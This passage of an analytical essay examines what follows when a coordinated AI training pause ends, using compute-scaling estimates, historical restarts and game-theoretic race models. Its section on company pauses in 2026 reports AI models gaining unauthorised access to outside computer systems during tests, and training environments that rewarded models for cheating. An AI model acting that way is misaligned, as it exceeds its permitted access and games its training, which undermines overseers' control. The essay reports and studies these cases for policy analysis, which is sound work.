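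Forethought applies the same idea to Plan A's growing stock of compute. It uses an estimate, which it attributes to the AI Futures Project, that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By 2033, the stock is about 100 times its size at the start of the deal, so an explosion would be 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040, the stock is about 10,000 times its starting size, so an explosion would be roughly 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

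The results depend heavily on the exponent *ε*, where research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *ε*. A fivefold gain in research speed for each tenfold increase in compute means that *ε* is about 0.7. Gan's value of 0.5 gives much smaller gains. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same value and labels it as assumed. The table includes 0.3 and 1 only for comparison.

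| Exponent | Speed-up with 100 × compute | One year becomes | Speed-up with 10,000 × compute | One year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 × | 92 days | 16 × | 23 days |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 10 × | 37 days | 100 × | 4 days |
| 0.7 (Forethought) | 25 × | 15 days | 625 × | 14 hours |
| 1 | 100 × | 4 days | 10,000 × | 53 minutes |

Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 makes the explosion last 2.5 times as long with a hundredfold stock and six times as long with a ten-thousandfold stock. Neither value comes from measuring real research at anything like these scales. Even so, with a hundredfold stock, every row except the first shortens a year to little more than a month, or less. A government that needs several months to react would not have enough time under either Gan's exponent or Forethought's.

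Dividing a year by the speed-up also somewhat overstates how much shorter the explosion would be. Part of the progress in the original year would have come from compute added during that year, and a much shorter explosion leaves no time to add it. In Gan's model, starting with 100 times the compute shortens the 18 months to 2.9 months, which is about six times as fast rather than ten. Starting with 10,000 times the compute shortens them to nine or ten days, about 57 times as fast rather than 100.

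### What could break the extrapolation

Some work, such as an experiment that runs for a week, takes time however many chips a company has. Extra chips can shorten a training run, but only as far as engineers can divide the work among them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research is closer to computer science, but it has some of these delays too.

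Even a small amount of fixed waiting time matters at very high speeds. If *f* is the fraction of the original year that extra compute cannot shorten, and *S* is the speed-up of everything else, the explosion takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*S* years. With *f* at 5 percent, Forethought's 25-fold speed-up gives 32 days, about twice as long as the simple calculation. The 625-fold speed-up gives 19 days, compared with 14 hours in the simple calculation. Multiplying the stock by another hundred therefore saves less than two weeks. An explosion could take a single day only if almost all the waiting in AI research disappeared, whereas much less of it would have to disappear for an explosion to take a month or two.

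Good ideas may also become harder to find as algorithms improve, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their equation for algorithmic progress. Suppose, for illustration, that *β*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, that *λ*, which sets how much extra compute speeds up research, is 0.5, and that algorithms were improving threefold a year when the pause began. If experimental compute then became 100 times as large and stayed there, algorithms would improve about twelvefold in the first year but only 1.9-fold in the second, as the easier discoveries ran out.

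In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software alone cannot drive an explosion, because lasting growth in algorithmic efficiency requires lasting growth in compute. That conclusion would not hold if AI researchers could substitute good ideas for compute.

Physical and mathematical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI fully automates AI research, it could still improve efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits. At recent rates, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. If this range is about right, the limits are too distant to prevent a dramatic jump. The stock of compute would affect how soon AI reached them.

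It is also possible that no software-driven explosion would occur without a pause. Whether a pause could cause one depends on the obstacle. If AI researchers could not start an explosion because they had too little compute for their experiments, a pause that let compute pile up might remove that obstacle. Forethought worries that under Plan A, the accumulated compute could create a fast explosion in a world that would not otherwise have had one. If the obstacle is the time that experiments take, or a shortage of ideas that more AI workers cannot supply, additional chips would help much less.

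### Telling the two models apart

The most direct test would come in the first year after a restart. Under the catch-up model, the first large AI models should come close to where the pre-pause trend would have put them. Under the resume model, the gap between capabilities and that trend should stay about as wide as it was on the restart date. If capabilities advanced by two and a half years' worth of progress in the first year after a three-year pause, developers would have recovered one and a half of the three lost years. Observers would also need to know how much compute went into each run, because a company that began cautiously with small runs could appear to follow the resume model when it had not tried to catch up.

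An experiment well below the frontier could provide some evidence earlier. Two teams would use the same methods and data, but one would go straight to a training run 100 times larger than its last, while the other would do a tenfold larger run first. If they ended with similar AI models, that would suggest experience from intermediate runs matters little, which would support the catch-up model. Most pauses would allow such an experiment. Companies that enter the industry late offer a rougher comparison because they can hire people and copy methods from those ahead, so their success may be weak evidence about a pause in which everybody had stopped.

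The exponent is easier to study while companies are still free to move compute around. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts at 66 percent, so the limit would cut its research compute 4.4-fold. That should make research about 2.8 times slower if the exponent is 0.7, and 2.1 times slower if it is 0.5. Noisy measures of research progress might hide a difference this small, although the audited compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would at least make the compute figures reliable.

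Companies could also give the same research problem to increasingly large teams of AI agents, with proportionally more chips for experiments, and time how long each team takes. If a hundred times as much compute solved the problem only three times as fast, the exponent for that kind of work would be about 0.24, and a year's worth of it would still take four months with that much more compute.

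## What happened when earlier pauses and limits ended?

Other technologies have stalled and restarted, and governments have lifted other shared limits for everyone on a single day. These cases provide some evidence about how pauses end.

### Heninger's search for overhangs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, looked for hardware overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where an important input kept improving while the technology itself did not. He used two datasets. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a product's average cost and production over time. The Discontinuous Progress Investigation, which AI Impacts had compiled, has 21 case studies, most of them records of the best performance so far. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

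He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth back to the trend, which is what the catch-up model predicts. When he found this pattern, he tried to work out whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a new law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had caused the burst.

The nearest match was the land speed record. Cars got steadily faster until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engines improved greatly because air forces wanted jets, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend before the record stalled again. Heninger adds that people spend very little on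 land speed records. In a field that mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and the jump would have been smaller.

Two other technologies progressed in roughly the pattern that imposing and then lifting a government ban might produce, but no ban was involved. Progress in optical cables stalled because engineers needed three improvements at once to build the next generation, and then it returned to its old trend. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts because physicists would exhaust one design before they invented another.

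Heninger also considered bans that governments later reversed. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During that time, manufacturing methods in general improved, and other countries kept brewing and distilling. He could not find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition. But Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

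He said he knew of no good example of overhang. He thought that if governments paused AI, they might never lift the ban, and that if they did, progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump.

The survey is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs would suggest, because Heninger does not report how many of them contain a pause caused by something outside the technology. If only five did, one partial match would not be a low rate. Many of the graphs also had no clear trend that a later burst could have returned to.

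Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban is still there when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and resumed most of them a year later under strict guidelines. The rules are still tighter than they were before the pause. This is a good reason to doubt that a full simultaneous restart will happen, but it isn't evidence of what would follow one.

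His other explanations do bear on that. When a technology is banned, investors stop expecting it to be the next big thing and move their money elsewhere. If the ban lasts more than a few years, students and experienced staff leave as well. The money might return quickly after the ban, but the people would take longer. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers hardly noticed when the record stopped rising. But AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products without them.

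The strength of these effects depends on how much business a ban leaves. Heninger was writing when AI companies depended largely on investors' hopes. A pause today that allowed inference would leave the leading companies with enough revenue to keep many of their engineers and go on buying chips.

A more basic objection appears on the AI Impacts blog. Progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a ban stops that research and no overhang builds up. Progress in AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anybody pauses. Judging by Belrose's figures, though, cheaper chips alone would probably create only a small overhang.

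### The naval treaties that lapsed in 1936

The interwar naval treaties come closer to a simultaneous restart, because several great powers became free on the same day to build battleships again. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed at Washington to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and to take a "holiday" from building new ones. The 1930 London treaty extended the holiday to the end of 1936.

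Governments had plenty of warning that the Washington treaty's naval limits would end. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Hull (1934) pointed out in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the limits would remain in force for two more years, which governments could use to negotiate. *The Times* of London called the withdrawal "universally foreseen", according to British Official Wireless' *Naval Treaty*.

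Governments also used the time to get ready. During 1936 the British navy asked Parliament for $51.5 million on top of a budget of $345 million, a request that Time magazine likened to the starting gun of a world naval race. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 July 1936 vol 315 cc1505-8* (1936) records the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, telling Parliament that he was ordering two battleships so that the builders could lay the keels in January 1937, the earliest the treaty permitted. To meet that date, Hoare placed the orders before the full specifications were ready and left the price for later. One member asked whether the few firms still able to build battleships would now raise their prices.

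Builders laid the keels of both British battleships the day after the treaties expired. British Paramount News' *Two for Navy* (1937), a cinema newsreel, carried the subtitle "Treaty Ends, Race Begins". A week later the United States ordered two battleships. Congress had provided the money on condition that another treaty power started first. In *Statement by President Roosevelt, January 8, 1937*, Roosevelt (1937) cited the British orders and a keel France had laid in December, and counted 11 capital ships under way in other countries. By the time of *Nations’ Armaments Race*, a newspaper report on the 1938 edition of the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the worldwide total was at least 25.

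Stockpiled shipbuilding capacity cannot explain this growth, at least in Britain, because capacity had shrunk. *Introductory*, the opening chapter of the British official history of war production, puts the shipbuilding workforce in 1935 at about half its level in the early 1920s, and the number of suitable berths in 1939 at half the number in 1930. It attributes the decline to a long depression in the industry. Hoare said that so few firms could do the work because of the lack of battleship orders.

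Demand for new battleships had built up during the building holiday, and so had designs for them. Three of the American battleships would be more than 26 years old before their replacements were finished. British designers had started planning new ships in 1928, when they expected the holiday to end in 1931, and resumed the work in 1935.

Being ready on the first day left Britain's first new battleships with smaller guns than their American counterparts. Britain had to order the guns by the end of 1935, so it chose 14-inch guns while it was still negotiating for a treaty limit of that size. Britain, France and the United States signed such a treaty in March 1936, but the limit could revert to 16 inches, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. It did so after Japan refused to join, and the United States, which laid its keels later, fitted 16-inch guns. An AI company that fixed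 the design of a huge training run a year before a restart might regret it for a similar reason.

The limits also ended less abruptly than the newsreel suggested. The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* reported in 1934 that Germany, France and Italy already had six modern battleships built or under construction. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, and France and Italy had special permission to replace some old ships early. After 1936, the new treaty still required its members to tell each other what they were building, but they could depart from its limits if a non-member exceeded them.

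It is hard to say how much of the naval race came from the end of the naval treaties. The US Naval Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who dates the race that culminated at Pearl Harbor from the failure of the London talks in 1936. But Germany was rearming and Japan was expanding in China, which would have given other navies reasons to build even if the treaties had lasted.

A reader of Heninger's survey proposed the naval treaties as an example he had missed, pointing to the US fleet's nearly tenfold growth over four years of war. Heninger then examined tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang between the wars for the US navy, and perhaps for the Italian navy, but not for the other great powers. Naval Gazing's writer persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and active ships with reserves. Some also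 seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger found no alternative accurate even to within a factor of two. He also thought a navy's tonnage mostly reflects how threatened its country feels.

Heninger does not name the dataset. Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* covers exactly the same years, but they say their data include only active warships, so either Heninger used a different dataset or the data do not match that description. Someone might be able to repeat the test with the updated version, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026). Even with perfect data, the war itself would still be the obvious explanation for American growth after 1940.

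The naval holiday differs most clearly from an AI pause in capacity and speed. Heavy guns and armour plate had few civilian buyers, so the industry that made them shrank during the holiday, whereas data centres could earn money from customers throughout a pause. Battleships also took years to build, and foreign governments could watch the work. The first of the British ships, *King George V*, entered service in late 1940, almost four years after its keel was laid. A large training run takes weeks or months, and outsiders may not know that it has begun.

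### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed end date. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did.

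On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first device two days later. More than 50 tests followed in little over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The restart surprised the Americans, but a series on that scale needs long preparation, and the Soviet laboratories knew it was coming. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that they would test in the autumn, at a meeting where the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected.

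President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, and the first took place on 15 September. Atmospheric tests took much longer to arrange, and the United States did not begin them until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet restart. In a broadcast that March, Kennedy said a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or its large laboratories on permanent standby. He also said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

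The usual counts of nuclear tests show how sharp the rebound was:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |

The 1958 peak was partly a rush to finish tests before the moratorium. Even so, the Soviet Union averaged about 34 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, as many as in 1958, although it did none for more than half of that period. The United States averaged about 26 a year, a third of its 1958 total but not far below its 1957 total. In number of tests, the Soviet Union fully made up for the pause and the United States partly did.

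Weapons designers kept working during the moratorium, so they accumulated untested ideas. This resembles a pause in which researchers are allowed to develop new training methods but not to try them at full scale. France, which had not joined the moratorium, conducted the three tests in 1960, and the Soviet government cited the French tests as one justification for resuming its own.

The number of tests does not measure how much the weapons improved, however. Designers learned from each test, but a better bomb did not help them design the next one, whereas a better AI model might help build its successor. Other countries could also detect most large explosions from far away, so the Soviet Union could hide its preparations but not the tests. A country that secretly resumed frontier training might be able to hide both the preparations and the training.

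### The Pacific halibut season

In the Pacific halibut fishery, a closure ended for all boats at once every year. A joint US-Canadian commission limited the total catch. The fishery opened on an announced date and closed once the fleet had caught about that much. No boat had its own share, so a skipper could get more fish only by catching them before somebody else did.

Owners responded by investing in larger boats and more gear, and newcomers joined them. As the fleet's catching power grew, managers had to shorten the season to keep the catch within the limit. Off British Columbia, it shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. By the early 1990s, the whole season on the main grounds off Alaska was typically two or three openings of about a day each. Crews worked without sleep and went out in dangerous weather, since a boat that stayed in harbour might lose much of its year's income. They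 abandoned lines they had no time to haul in. Most of the catch arrived at once, so processors had to freeze it, and it sold for less than fresh fish.

Canada introduced individual quotas in 1991, and the United States did the same in Alaska in 1995. Each quota holder received a percentage of the total catch and could take it at any time in a season of about eight months. The frantic openings stopped almost immediately. The boats and gear were largely the same as the year before, but a skipper no longer gained fish by being first.

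The halibut case is useful evidence about accumulated capacity. The large stock of boats made the race short and intense, but did not cause the race by itself. The case also suggests that a known opening date encourages people to build capacity for it, although the halibut fleet grew over many seasons, while a training pause might end only once.

The main difference from AI is that halibut fishers were dividing a fixed total. Each boat's catch left less for the others, while one company's training run does not use up another's chance to train. Being first may still be very valuable in AI, but nobody knows how valuable. Regulators also cannot measure AI capabilities the way they can weigh a catch at the dock.

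### The company pauses of 2026

The best evidence from AI itself comes from two companies that halted some of their own training in the summer of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the affected work case by case.

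On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Its statements mention no halt to pretraining or to the service it sells to customers.

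OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra would be available soon, and by November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now requires monitoring of much more of its training than it did before the pause, which uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. This fits Heninger's observation that permanent rules often replace a ban.

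Anthropic paused part of its AI training after several incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises, with software to run and grade them. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models and, briefly, its own. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring software.

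During an earlier freeze, Anthropic built up a stock of safer and better training tasks. By spring 2026 its staff were producing new training environments faster than they could check them, and some of these rewarded models for cheating. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and allowed those back only after fixing them. The improved stock could make later training faster as well as safer, but Anthropic has not given figures for how training went afterwards.

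Neither company had time to build up much of an overhang. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is slightly below MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, it grows by only about 9 percent in two weeks. That is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models. Both companies could also use their chips for other work in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic resumed paused work piece by piece as they met their new safety requirements, not on a date known in advance. Rivals had no common restart date to prepare for, and no agreement obliged them to wait. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that nobody had formally agreed to slow down. He also mentioned less flattering explanations for the companies' caution, such as a compute shortage or a wish to cut spending before going public.

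*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only one other leading developer had disclosed a pause before Anthropic did. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a rival's better model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused the leading companies of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models. The two pauses overlapped, but each company was responding to its own incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

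## Why might states and companies race when the pause ends?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

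When the pause ends for everyone on the same date, companies can no longer count on their rivals to hold back, just as if the pause had collapsed. The gap between them may also be smaller than when the pause began, because developers behind the frontier could keep training weaker models while the leaders were paused. If reaching the next big advance first is worth a lot, companies may race even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

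### Close rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

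Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

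*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

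| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the figures for five teams to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

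When a verified pause ends, rivals could well be close together and know it, because inspectors would have been counting everyone's chips for years. That combination is dangerous in this model. However, the model's teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't see a rival cutting corners and respond.

### The prize for arriving first

Companies might hurry even if they couldn't gain anything by cutting safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds each company's safety effort fixed and lets it choose only how much of its compute goes into research on more capable models. In this setup, a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

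Gan again uses the scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, but now assumes this is the pace when three companies race. If a single rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximised their combined value, the same progress would take 69 months.

The difference comes from how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point of risk. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this, and another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition for the prize.

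Neither competing for the prize nor ignoring some of the danger from their own research is enough to make companies race this fast. When they do both, they put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. Without the prize, they would put in only 0.33 percent. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would put in 3.1 percent.

However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would settle on 50 percent. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for companies to race that fast, but it cannot show that they would.

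The number of companies also affects the pace. The same progress takes about 28 months with two companies and under 15 with four, assuming that an extra company doesn't add danger of its own. If it does, each company may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

A promise by one company to go slowly achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. Companies would also keep racing under safety rules that don't limit speed. In Gan's example, if regulators made every company spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the racing companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls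 and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

In this model, publishing every discovery immediately would remove the incentive to race, since nobody could get ahead. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their algorithms might therefore reduce racing when training restarts. It probably wouldn't eliminate it, because companies with more chips could still make better use of the same algorithms, and any delay in publishing would give the discoverer a head start.

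### When rivals can respond

Companies and governments can also change course when they see what others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed of AI development is 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

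A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) faster than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing if the effective hazard is below 0.5, because the danger is too small to outweigh the extra profit from racing. If the hazard is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even against a rival that always races, so constant racing by both is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too.

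In this middle range, what happens after a simultaneous restart depends on what the firms expect one another to do. With a common date, everyone knows when racing becomes legal, but not whether anyone will race. If most companies spend the last year of the pause preparing huge training runs, as the British navy prepared its battleships, each company has good reason to expect a race.

Two firms can sustain pacing if each agrees to pace as long as the other does and threatens to race permanently if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is not too high, this threat works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to a race. But each firm has to notice quickly when the other speeds up. If new models stay hidden for six months and *g* is one half, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. In the middle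 range of danger, the threat no longer deters once the detection delay is past a certain length.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better information makes restraint easier, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it usually makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish rivals for what they see them do. Publishing everyone's capabilities on the restart date could therefore help if inspectors stayed and rivals could still slow down together, but it could do harm if nobody had a way to respond.

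Firms may also race because they don't trust each other to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each suspect the other would never stop, however great the danger. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race for ever. Faster detection doesn't always help in the moderate case, because a firm then also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

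### An agreement that runs out of time

Rivals may start racing before the pause officially ends if it becomes harder to enforce. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works through an example with two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

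Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the frontier if the leader stopped advancing. In the example it is 12 months, twice the original lag, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes and must rely on its own, slower research for the last stretch.

Now suppose both countries pause for three years while their compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that breaks out late in the pause has many more chips for research than it had at the start. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, so the leader has less and less time to discover a breakout and restart its own training.

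Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1 to each. If one country breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country would do better by breaking out, whatever the other did.

Inspections make breakout riskier. A country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 if inspectors don't discover it in time. If they do, the other country restarts and both get 1, the same as in an open race. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery lowers the expected payoff from breakout to about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1), which is no better than complying. As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, and faster inspections cost more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that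 is its whole gain from avoiding a race.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Average time inspectors may take to discover a breakout | Cost of inspections to each country | Is cooperation supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 | Yes |
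| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

This date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
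| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
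| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer without making a breakout more rewarding. It raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and the countries are willing to pay more for inspections. Gan assumes that inspectors can check the safety research too.

More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause, because its own research keeps it advancing once it has little left to learn from the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But even these two countries could begin an agreement if inspections cost half the original amount.

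Plan A's pause lasts five years, and 18.9 months is less than a third of that, but the figure isn't a forecast of how long Plan A would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control, and that the monitoring costs are illustrative. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. Cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

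Deterrence in this model also provides only weak security. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive even if it is temporary. But in the example, the leader would still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts, even if the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full three years.

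The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it depends only on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow. If governments froze both chips and methods, catch-up time would stay roughly constant, and this reason for an agreement to fail would disappear.

### A known last day

A published restart date can also weaken a pause because sanctions end with the pause, so a country that breaks out later expects less punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that a head start is worth 20 to the country and that it expects punishment worth 2 for each month the pause has left. With a year left, the punishment of 24 would outweigh the head start. With nine months left, the punishment would be only 18. The country would therefore gain by breaking out at any time in the last ten months.

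Other countries can make the same calculation. In a 36-month pause, they will expect the agreement to fail at month 26, when breakout becomes worthwhile. They will then expect sanctions to end at month 26 too, which makes breakout worthwhile ten months earlier, from month 16. The same reasoning moves the expected end to month 16 and makes breakout worthwhile from month 6, and one more round makes it worthwhile from the first day. If everyone reasons this way, the pause collapses as soon as it begins, although it might have benefited them all.

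Real governments are unlikely to follow the argument that far, because each would have to be confident that the others were making the same calculation and expected it to do so too. Countries may also value the pause itself, or doubt that breaking out early would keep them ahead for long. Britain ordered its battleships early but still waited for the naval treaties to expire before laying the keels. A pause might break down only in its last few months, or hold until the end while countries do a great deal to prepare in ways it allows.

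In Gan's model, the last months of a pause could even be the safest. In the three-year example with cheap inspections, a follower that broke out after month 31.8 would not have time to overtake the paused leader before the pause ended. That makes the last months safer if breaking out is worthwhile only when the follower overtakes the leader. But between near equals, even a lead of a month or two on the restart date might be valuable, and the last months would then be the most dangerous.

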